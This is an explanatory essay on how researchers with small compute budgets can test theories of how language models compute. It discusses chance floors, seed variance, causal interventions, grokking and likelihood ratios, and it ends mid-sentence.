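# Testing theories of mechanism in AI models when the benchmark only responds at large scale

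## What a theory of mechanism claims and what a benchmark measures

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers study both what these models can do and how they do it, and the two questions are easy to confuse. To measure what a model can do, researchers use a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that scores the model's answers regardless of how it produced them. To explain how the model does it, they propose a mechanism-level theory, a claim about which internal computation, part of the architecture or training process produces an ability. Researchers mostly test such theories in small models, because they have enough computing power to train small models many times and examine their internals. But on many benchmarks small models do no better than guessing, so a group with a theory and a modest computing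 budget may have no benchmark that can test the theory.

Suppose a group can train models of up to about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and has a theory about how models chain two facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026) worked at roughly this size in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. For example, a model that knows "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to give the birth year of Barack's wife without writing down the "bridge" between the two facts, Michelle. Wang and colleagues had found in 2024 that small models trained on such problems form a circuit (a group of internal components that together do one job), in which the lower layers work out the bridge and the upper layers look up a fact about it. These models still failed on facts they had seen only outside a chain. Venuto and Venuto suspected this was because the training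 data never showed those facts in the position where the upper layers do their look-up. They trained an 8-layer model (a little under 60 million parameters, by the usual count) on invented facts about 200 entities, and added copies of the single facts, padded to put them in that position. Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose from near zero to 100%.

The obvious way to test whether any of this holds for models that learn from ordinary text is a benchmark of two-step questions in plain English. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) uses one that is close to the simplest possible. The prompt lists the birth years of three people, then gives three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", each linking a new person to someone on the list. The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people, and guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Allen-Zhu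 trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly every design stayed within five points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that lead disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Models of 1.3 billion parameters with a smaller training budget also had near-random scores on BabiLong, an established suite that buries short reasoning problems in irrelevant text. Models therefore first score clearly above chance on the birth-year questions at eighty times the size that the group can train.

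### The vocabulary of a training run

Scale means the size of a training run, which researchers state in parameters, in tokens or in arithmetic operations. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which software cuts text before a model reads it. Arithmetic operations go by the name FLOPs, for floating-point operations, and the standard approximation, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a list of open models, is

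FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. A model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs. A model of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which Allen-Zhu calls academic scale, takes about a sixtieth of that.

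Most current language models are Transformers. Their central component, attention, lets the model use every earlier token when it predicts the next one. Linear models, such as Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet, process the input in order and update a fixed-size memory with each token. They are attractive mainly because the computation per token does not grow with the length of the input.

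The pretraining loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions. It is computed as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is an imperfect substitute for a benchmark that small models fail. It falls smoothly as runs grow, but it averages over everything the text calls for, so a model with a lower loss can still be worse at a single skill. Every linear model in Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter group had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain Transformer but was worse at recalling a birth year stated in a prompt with 500 tokens of padding.

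Before a run starts, experimenters choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. They also choose a seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, including the parameters' starting values. Changing only the seed changes the final score. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) puts these differences at 2 to 4 percentage points of benchmark accuracy at academic scale, as large as many of the improvements reported at that scale.

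Experimenters who cannot afford to train the model they care about often train a smaller one, called a proxy model, and hope to learn about the larger model from it. They can also replace web text with a synthetic task that requires a single skill. A program generates examples of the task in unlimited quantity and at adjustable difficulty. Venuto and Venuto use invented facts for a task of this kind. Part 4.1 has five synthetic tasks, including one that measures how many steps a model can reason through without writing anything down and another that measures how many facts it can store per parameter.

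### Emergent capabilities and the chance floor

A benchmark's chance floor is the score that random guessing earns. Any ranking of models at that floor is due to luck. Abilities that rise above the floor only at large scale are usually called emergent, after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Performance stays near chance until scale reaches some threshold, then climbs well above chance. The paper's examples use models from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Performance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, stayed at chance until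 Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real changes in the models or products of all-or-nothing scoring, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts.

The scale at which a benchmark starts to respond depends on how the models are trained, so a claim that it "only responds at large scale" can go out of date. Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower these thresholds, and results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, support this. In their survey, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on MMLU, and clear success took 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Allen-Zhu trained a plain Transformer of 3 billion parameters on a recent, heavily filtered corpus with about 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs, less than a fifteenth of the compute that clear success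 took in the survey. It scores 53%, where guessing would score 25%.

Word in Context also shows how a chance-level score can mislead people who reason about mechanisms. When GPT-3 scored at chance with 175 billion parameters, its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a larger model with the same one-directional design, later passed the test. GPT-3's developers could not tell from its score alone whether the design was flawed or the model had too little training.

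### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use benchmark results to support several kinds of claim, which need quite different evidence. The weakest claim is that an ability exists, for example that some model can chain two facts without writing down the step between them. One score clearly above the floor is nearly enough to support that, though the inference can still be wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers often report a good result on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically, even though leaked test questions or errors in the answer key can distort the score.

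A claim that a design improves an ability needs a comparison. Allen-Zhu's main example is the Canon layer, a small added connection that mixes each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it. To show that these layers help, Allen-Zhu trained matched pairs of Transformers with and without them. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on lm-eval, an average of 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

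The claim that a given mechanism produces the ability needs more evidence than a benchmark score, because different mechanisms can earn the same score. According to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a model that answers two-hop questions correctly may have inferred the answer in two steps or learned a shortcut that imitates the inference. The solution the paper finds in a one-layer model is a shortcut. Wrong answers don't identify the mechanism either. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier studies of model internals found that a model often retrieves the bridge correctly but its higher layers don't use it. A benchmark scores that failure the same as a failure to retrieve the bridge.

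In their survey, Berti and colleagues report an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that an accuracy curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot settle questions of mechanism. On this view, settling them requires finding a simpler internal description of the network that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues therefore ask whether a circuit tracks the ability and whether tampering with it changes what the model does. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) uses the same tools to measure how much each benchmark depends on a given ability. It disables the parameters that the ability relies on and measures how far a model's scores fall.

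Benchmarks can still help test theories of mechanism, because these theories often have consequences for designs that a benchmark can check. Allen-Zhu suspects that the elaborate memory update in Gated DeltaNet does little more than mix neighbouring tokens. If so, supplying that mixing by other means, such as Canon layers, should eliminate Gated DeltaNet's advantage over the much simpler GLA. If the update does something else that these tasks need, the advantage should survive. Gated DeltaNet led at every size without Canon layers, but with them the two designs came within 0.3 points of each other on lm-eval. A test like this is discriminating, meaning that rival theories predict results that differ by more than the noise.

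### The treatment effect and four types of validity

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a compact way to say what such a comparison estimates. They treat every question about a training choice as a question of cause and effect, and define the effect of a change as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The formula is the difference between the average result of many models trained with the change and the average result of many trained without it, with everything else kept the same. The table explains each symbol, using Allen-Zhu's largest comparison of Transformers as the example.

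| Symbol | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ψ (psi) | the training recipe: everything the experimenters control | a Transformer of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens |
| a | the treatment: the change under study | adding Canon layers |
| ∅ | no change | the plain Transformer |
| y | the outcome: whatever the experimenters measure | accuracy on MMLU |
| y(a), y(∅) | the outcome with and without the change | 62.4% and 60.6% |
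| E[…] | the average over repeated runs | the better of two learning rates stands in for it |
| τ (tau) | the treatment effect | about 1.8 points |

The last two rows show where a good real experiment falls short of the formula. Allen-Zhu did not repeat seeds at this size, because one run costs about $100,000. The models with Canon layers also use a reduced form of position encoding (the component that gives a Transformer information about the order of its tokens), so the 1.8 points estimate the effect of the two changes together. That estimate is good enough to support a claim about the design as a whole, but it can't show which part of the design produced the effect.

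König and colleagues use four types of validity from the social sciences to classify the ways an estimate can go wrong. Statistical validity is about whether the estimate is reliable, given how few runs it is based on. Internal validity is about whether a reliable difference reflects a real cause. For instance, newer models with new architectures tend to score higher, but their makers also changed the training data over the same years, so the architecture may not have caused any of the improvement.

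An effect is externally valid if it carries over to the setting that matters. Strictly, this requires τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ), where ψ′ is the recipe for a small proxy model and ψ is the recipe for the large target model. König and colleagues point out that experiments on proxies cannot establish this alone; it also requires experiments at larger scale.

Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome represent what the researchers meant them to. In the birth-year test, for example, the facts are in the prompt, but the theory of Venuto and Venuto concerns facts that a model stored in its parameters during training. A model could be good at using one kind of fact and bad at using the other. König and colleagues analyze only cheap substitutes for a treatment or an outcome. They do not consider whether the original benchmark measures the intended ability, a question that anyone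 testing a theory of mechanism must also address.

### Four conditions for a test of a theory of mechanism

The formula describes the effect of a change. To test rival theories, we also need each theory's prediction of that effect. We call one theory's prediction τ₁ and its rival's τ₂. The benchmark must then meet four conditions.

**The rival theories must predict different scores.** If they predict the same score (τ₁ = τ₂), no result can favour either theory, however precise the measurement. The benchmark therefore needs construct validity for the dispute, meaning that its tasks must depend on the computation the theories disagree about. lm-eval does not meet this requirement for theories about how a model finds information in its input, because most of its questions depend on knowledge stored in the parameters. At 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers scores 67.9 on lm-eval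 and the matching Transformer scores 67.1. When the two models have to recall a birth year from a prompt with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet succeeds 68.2% of the time and the Transformer 98.2%.

**The scores respond at a scale where the theory can be tested.** When models score at chance, y(a) and y(∅) both average the guessing score, so τ is zero whichever theory is true. König and colleagues make the same point about proxies, noting that by definition nobody can study an emergent behaviour in models below its threshold. Scores near the ceiling are equally uninformative. All 24 of Allen-Zhu's designs score above 99% on a popular test that hides one conspicuous sentence in 500 tokens of text. A large model released by somebody else may score above chance, but that helps little if the theory concerns training and the group testing it cannot retrain the model with the change.

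**The predicted difference exceeds the noise.** Statistical validity requires the gap between τ₁ and τ₂ to be larger than the variation between seeds and between samples of questions. Canon layers raise lm-eval scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points in runs of a trillion tokens or more. At academic scale, where scores swing by 2 to 4 points, Allen-Zhu could see no clear gain.

**The result holds for the models that the theory is about.** This is external validity, and the evidence needed to establish it depends on how much the theory claims. Venuto and Venuto limit their claim to two-step questions in a small controlled model, and they expect that larger models may spread the computation over more components. A theory about language models in general needs evidence from large ones. Most disputes don't require effects to be equal in small and large models, since it is often enough for the same theory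 to be better supported in both.

Internal validity adds no condition on the benchmark. It requires that a difference have the cause the experimenters name, which depends on how they run the comparison.

A benchmark can meet all four conditions for one theory and fail them for another. In runs of a trillion tokens, lm-eval is a good test of the theory that Gated DeltaNet's memory update mainly mixes neighbouring tokens. Rival theories predict different effects of Canon layers on the gap, the scores are far above chance at 1.3 billion parameters, and the pattern repeats at 3 and 8 billion. In runs of only 100 billion tokens, lm-eval fails as a test of this theory because the differences can't be distinguished from noise. The birth-year test is a worse test of Venuto and Venuto's theory. Below 8 billion parameters, scores are so close to chance that they would hide any effect. Above that size,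 the questions would still be about facts in the prompt, and a theory of stored facts makes no clear prediction about those.

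## Deciding what result would separate rival mechanisms

The first of the four conditions is the only one a group can check before it trains a model. The group writes down what each rival theory predicts for a proposed test, and drops the test if the predictions are the same. It should do this before it sees any scores, because people who know a score can usually make their theory fit it.

A usable prediction specifies the model, the measurement and the range of results that would count against the theory. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, show how a well-known claim, that models improve with scale, can lack these details. Under the weak version of the claim, error on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute, and a curve that flattened out would refute it. Under the strong version, new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error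 falls. The strong version doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so no benchmark result can count against it. A theory of mechanism has the same defect if it specifies only that a circuit "contributes to" reasoning.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change anyone's mind. If r is the result and T₁ and T₂ are the rival theories, then

P(T₁ | r) / P(T₂ | r) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(r | T₁) / P(r | T₂)]

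The left side is the odds on T₁ against T₂ after the result, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if T₁ is true divided by its probability if T₂ is true. If the result is equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however large the model is. A larger model helps only if the theories' predictions differ more for it than for a small one.

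Associative recall, a common test of how models find information in their input, is a good example. The prompt lists pairs of symbols, each a key and its value, and then repeats one key as a query. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3. One theory is that the model uses induction, first linking each key to its value, usually by copying information about the key to the value's position, and then searching for the position linked to C. A rival theory is that it uses direct retrieval, where a single layer picks out the answer when processing the query.

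Suppose a model answers 91% of such questions correctly, and a group thinks a score near 91% has a probability of 0.3 under either theory. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so if the group began with even odds, the result leaves them unchanged.

Now suppose the group can check whether information about the key is present at the value's position. The group expects to find this information in 95% of models that use induction and, because of measurement error, in 5% of models that use direct retrieval. If the information is present, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which turns even odds into 19 to 1 in favour of induction, a probability of 95%. If it is absent, even odds become 19 to 1 in favour of direct retrieval.

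### Similar accuracy from different mechanisms

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, made this check on the Transformer and six architectures that need less compute, which they group as state space models. The six include Mamba and DeltaNet (the predecessors of Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet) and a hybrid called Based. They trained two-layer models from scratch on about 100,000 prompts, each with 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The models' width, which is how many numbers represent each token, ranged from 16 to 256. Each experiment took about 200 models, and the whole project used less than 10,000 GPU-hours.

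To find the mechanism, they used a causal intervention, which means changing something inside the model and watching the output. They first corrupted the relevant key in the prompt, which made the right answer improbable. Then they ran the corrupted prompt again and, between the two layers, overwrote the model's internal state at one position with the state from the intact prompt. If the right answer became probable again, the missing information must have passed through that position. Recovery at the value's position indicates induction, recovery at the query means that the first layer has already retrieved the answer, and recovery at the key's position means that the second layer retrieves it. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that models of width 256 assigned to the right answer.

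| Architecture | Intact prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Mamba and Based use different mechanisms. The interventions separate them by more than 80 points, in opposite directions, while on intact prompts Mamba scores only slightly lower than Based. Mechanisms can differ even within one architecture. Mamba scored 74.4 at width 32 and 79.4 at width 64, but the narrower model retrieved the answer in its second layer and the wider one in its first.

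Accuracy can separate theories of mechanism without examining the model's internals if the theories predict different effects of removing a layer. If Mamba retrieves the answer in a single layer, a one-layer Mamba should succeed, while an architecture that needs two steps should fail with one layer. At width 256, Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer and 91.25% with two. The one-layer Transformer and Based models failed to learn the task.

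Arora and colleagues then revised their verdict on Mamba. Each Mamba layer contains a short convolution, which works much like a Canon layer, and without it Mamba could not learn associative recall. They intervened on the convolution in the ten Mamba models with non-negligible performance. In nine of them, it carried the key's information past the value to the next key in the list. Mamba was therefore linking keys to values within a single layer, at a position nobody had checked, and they concluded that it too performs induction.

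The original measurement was sound, but the prediction drawn from the theory of induction was too narrow. To see the effect in the worked example, suppose that half of all models that use induction store the link somewhere other than the value's position. The probability of finding nothing at that position is then about 0.5 under induction and still 0.95 under direct retrieval, so the likelihood ratio in favour of direct retrieval falls from 19 to 1.9. A group should list the other places where the mechanism could be before it treats a missing signal as strong evidence.

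The same model can also use different mechanisms on different tasks. In a second recall task, Arora and colleagues generated prompts from a small grammar, so a key and its value were not always adjacent. Mamba without short convolutions learned this task well, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based at 92.2%. On this task, restoring the value's position brought the answer back, as it does in a Transformer. Anyone proposing that Mamba retrieves by convolution therefore has to specify the task.

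### Testing for Newton's laws in a model of orbits

Another way to separate theories is to give a trained model a new task and see how it generalizes from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a Transformer of 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens) to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. But Kepler could also predict orbits accurately from geometric patterns, without Newton's account of the forces behind them. A model that had learned Newton's laws and a model that had learned only patterns would both predict orbits well, so the likelihood ratio for this result is close to 1.

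The two theories predict different behavior on an unfamiliar task. In Newtonian mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities form a state that determines everything else about their motion. A model that relies on this state should treat situations with similar states similarly, even when the task is new. Vafa and colleagues built 100 small datasets of 100 examples, in which the quantity to predict was a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset (trained it a little further) and compared the copies' predictions on new inputs. They call this an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

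They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all physically meaningless, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a control, they repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that had direct access to the true state, and recovered Newton's law all five times. Without this control, the wrong formulas might be explained by a fault in the formula search or by too few examples.

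The board game Othello allows a more exact version of the probe, because two sequences of moves either lead to the same board or do not. Vafa and colleagues measured two quantities over many fine-tuned copies:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = P(different predictions | different boards)

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A Transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always proposed legal moves, yet it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. They then tested a rival theory, that the model mainly tracks which moves are legal. If so, it should confuse two different boards more often when they allow the same moves, and it did. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for the others.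 The four other architectures they tried all showed a gap in the same direction.

These results are evidence against the model reasoning from the whole board, but they don't show that it lacks information about the board. In a separate test, the Transformer was fine-tuned to predict which player had more pieces. Training on games raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%, although the same training had produced no gain on the probe. The probe also needs a candidate theory to compare with the model, so it can reject Newton's laws but can't identify what the model uses instead.

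### Following a mechanism through training

Internal measurements can also show when a mechanism forms. The standard example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied one-layer Transformers that learned addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The main model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized them but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

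From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the model turns numbers into angles and adds them as rotations. For a possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

which is largest when c is the right answer. The model adds up this quantity for five values of k, called the key frequencies, so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. To check the account they intervened in both directions. Removing the key frequencies from the model's output reduced performance to chance. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%.

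They then used these two interventions to define progress measures, which change steadily while the headline score stays flat. Restricted loss is the model's error when only the key frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is its error on the training sums when only those frequencies are removed. The model memorized the training sums until pass 1,400. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the rotation mechanism was taking over, but the error on unseen sums barely moved. That error fell sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the model shed what it had memorized. Dating the mechanism by the jump in accuracy would therefore have placed it thousands of passes too late.

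Researchers can apply the measures only in retrospect, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say that they could not have predicted when the jump would come, and that their measures are specific to small networks on this one task. Even there, researchers cannot tell from perfect accuracy which mechanism a network uses. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Zhong and colleagues' finding that Transformers learn modular addition by one of two algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza".

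### What interventions can miss

In probing, an older technique, researchers train a simple classifier to read a fact from a model's internal state. Success shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. Interventions go further by showing that changing an internal state changes the output, but they can still mislead when a network has more than one way to reach an answer.

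If a network has two independent pathways that are each sufficient, restoring the information on either one brings the answer back, so a researcher who tries only one will think the explanation is complete. A researcher who disables them one at a time may decide that neither matters, because the network still works through the other. Researchers can address this by testing several locations and by removing parts as well as restoring them. In the models of width 256, Arora and colleagues restored three positions and only one brought the answer back, which makes a second sufficient pathway through the other two unlikely.

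Researchers can measure how often their methods go wrong if they already know the right answer. For this purpose, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small Transformers with known circuits. An existing training method rewards a network when interventions on chosen components have the effects they would have in the intended circuit. They found that a network trained this way could be perfectly accurate, and its chosen components could respond correctly, while other components still affected the output. They therefore added a penalty for any effect from outside the circuit. On 16 of the resulting models, they compared five methods of finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing, whereas earlier comparisons had been much less clear. These are easy cases, though, because each network performs a single task with a circuit that the researchers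 chose for it.

For ordinary language models nobody knows the true circuit, so a benchmark needs an agreed way of scoring proposals. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a measure called faithfulness:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the model's preference between two competing answers, N is the whole model, C is the model with only the proposed circuit working, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that hurt performance, so Mueller and colleagues report separately how well circuits perform and how closely they match the model. They compared methods on four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions. Attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect on the output, were best at finding circuits, along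 with methods that learn which components to keep. A second track tested how well methods find where a model represents a given concept. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal state into readable parts, did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition improved results on both tracks, partly by combining several circuit-finding methods.

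MIB notes that the altered input a researcher compares with the original partly defines the task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". If the altered input replaces a name with a random one, the researcher finds a circuit for preferring the right name to a random name, which is a narrower ability than producing the right name. Rival theories therefore need to make predictions about the same altered input.

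A model generally has to perform a task well before an analysis of its mechanism means anything. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that researchers have studied for years, completes 92% of the sentences about Mary and John correctly but answers only 3% of the science questions correctly. Internal measurements can distinguish between models with the same high score, but they can't make a benchmark useful if the available models fail it.

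### Jumps in performance and internal change

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call a sudden rise in a benchmark score provocative but incomplete evidence that a model has reorganized internally, because outward behaviour is not enough to establish an internal change. They reserve "emergence" for cases in which a simpler description of a system's interior predicts what it does. For example, a few quantities such as pressure and total mass are enough to predict a fluid's flow without tracking each molecule.

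They share the worry about all-or-nothing scoring but have other reasons for caution. The comparison with water freezing is weak, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" covers a vast body of text and billions of interacting parameters. Most importantly, training adjusts every part of a language model to fit its data, so a new ability may be something that training built piece by piece. They compare this to a computer program that works only once its last component is in place, so its performance jumps even though nothing in it has reorganized.

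A jump in the score is weak evidence of internal reorganization because a jump is also quite probable without one. It can also be wrong to infer from a flat score that nothing has reorganized, since the mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' model formed while its score on unseen sums was flat. Krakauer and colleagues would accept as evidence an internal change that coincides with the improvement. They cite work by Guth and Ménard on an image-recognition network, in which the statistical structure of the weights changes form at the point where the error peaks before falling again.

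Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees and calls the abilities genuinely emergent, because they arise from many simple nonlinear units working together and can't be derived from the behaviour of single neurons. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't help to choose between induction and direct retrieval, since both mechanisms involve many units working together.

A more practical reply is that engineers need only the behaviour. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe how engineers already compare designs in small models and rely on the regular fall of the loss with scale to predict which will do best in large ones. None of this requires knowing how the model computes its answers. This is a good reply if the question is which model to build and engineers can test the model on everything they will use it for. It is weaker when the model has to do something new. Someone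 who needs planetary positions can use Vafa and colleagues' model as it is, but its near-perfect record on orbits would not reveal that its predictions of force are nonsense.

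## Checking whether a benchmark can tell small models apart

Even when rival theories predict different scores on a benchmark, the benchmark may not be able to distinguish them in the models a group can afford to train. To check, the group needs to know the score expected from random guessing, the sampling error from using a limited number of questions, the variation between training runs, and the difference in scores that the theories predict.

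Part of this check requires no training, because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, used checkpoints of SmolLM3, a released model with 3 billion parameters, to see when scores on Portuguese benchmarks start to rise. On some benchmarks, scores did not rise 5% above their floor until SmolLM3 had trained on 755 billion to more than a trillion tokens. Those benchmarks may not distinguish between models trained on only 100 billion tokens, although Portuguese was a small part of SmolLM3's training text and the scores of a model trained mostly on Portuguese might rise sooner.

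### What guessing would score

A test with four options per question has a floor of 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the options. In a yes/no test where 60% of the answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60%. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of openly released models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) dropped the yes/no benchmark BoolQ because models usually swung between giving the more common answer and the less common one. Such swings change a model's score without any change in its ability.

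The floor is less obvious when the model writes its own answer. In the two-hop birth-year test, the model writes up to ten tokens, and the answer counts as correct if they contain the right year. Guessing among the three years in the prompt scores 33.3%, but a model that writes something else can score lower. Many of Allen-Zhu's models scored below 33.3% when the prompt contained a lot of unrelated text. A model that scores 20% may reason as well as one that scores 33% but give one of the listed years less often.

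Shortcuts, such as repeating the year closest to the question, can raise the score a model gets without doing the task. Allen-Zhu pairs the people at random, so a rule based on position also scores a third. An easier one-hop version states five people's birth years directly. The last person's year is always closest to the question in this version, so the test asks about the first person instead.

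A score at the floor may also mean that the model hasn't learned the format. The one-hop version is a good control because its final sentence has the same form. With no unrelated text in the prompt, all 24 of Allen-Zhu's designs scored at least 99.1% on it. Rewording the two-hop questions, asking about cities or colleges instead of years, and adding three worked examples to the prompt all left two-hop accuracy near chance. The models therefore seem unable to do the second step. On other benchmarks, the format is an obstacle. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compared ways of running benchmarks on 2-billion-parameter models and found the multiple-choice format the least informative, which fits earlier evidence that small models haven't learned it.

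### Sampling error on the birth-year test

If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The birth-year test has 1,000 questions at each length of unrelated text. For a guessing model, p is 1/3, so the standard error is √(0.222 / 1,000) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points. A guessing model would score between 30.4% and 36.3% about 95% of the time, and two guessing models would differ by more than 4.1 points about one time in twenty.

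In Allen-Zhu's trillion-token runs, all designs but the two largest Transformers scored within 5 points of chance. In Allen-Zhu's earlier runs, models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens scored 30% to 36%, almost exactly the range that guessing would produce on 1,000 questions.

A score 4 points above chance is weaker evidence of ability when it is the best of many attempts. Allen-Zhu reports each design's best score over two or three learning rates, and the designs that score near chance account for 56 runs. If all 56 were guessing independently, the highest score would on average be about 3.4 points above chance. A group that tests its best run as if it were the only one will often find an effect that isn't there.

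The 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored about 50%, which is 11 standard errors above chance, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the score is poor evidence about the mechanism behind it. A model that made the two-step inference on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%. A model that never made the inference, but could always rule out one wrong year and guessed between the other two, would also score 50%.

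### Equal scores at the floor

The other designs' similar scores don't show that the designs are equally good at two-step reasoning, because scores at chance level would hide any difference. Adding questions wouldn't help, since it would only confirm more precisely that the models are guessing. Allen-Zhu found that Transformers and linear models differ clearly in multi-step retrieval on synthetic tasks that small models can learn.

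Allen-Zhu also argues that if these models have barely learned to combine two facts, comparing them on any benchmark probably involves almost no two-step reasoning, whatever its questions were written to test. A gap between two models on a "reasoning" benchmark may then come from knowledge or familiarity with the format.

Training larger models is expensive, since comparing designs requires a separate run for each one. Allen-Zhu also expects the problem to recur with harder questions, as models large enough to answer two-step questions would presumably fail at three-step ones.

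### Variation between runs and checkpoints

When models score above the floor, the usual problem is that scores vary between seeds, much more on some tests than on others. At academic scale, Allen-Zhu found differences of up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, up to 9 on FDA and up to 8 on SWDE. FDA and SWDE both require the model to find information in a document and write it out. The differences were about as large when the training data came in the same order and only the parameters' initial values changed.

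Scores also fluctuate within a single run. In Allen-Zhu's larger runs, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions changed by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next, about as much as Canon layers improved it. The result of comparing final checkpoints can therefore depend on when training happened to stop.

If s is the standard deviation of scores across seeds and k is the number of runs per design, a cautious estimate of the error of a difference is

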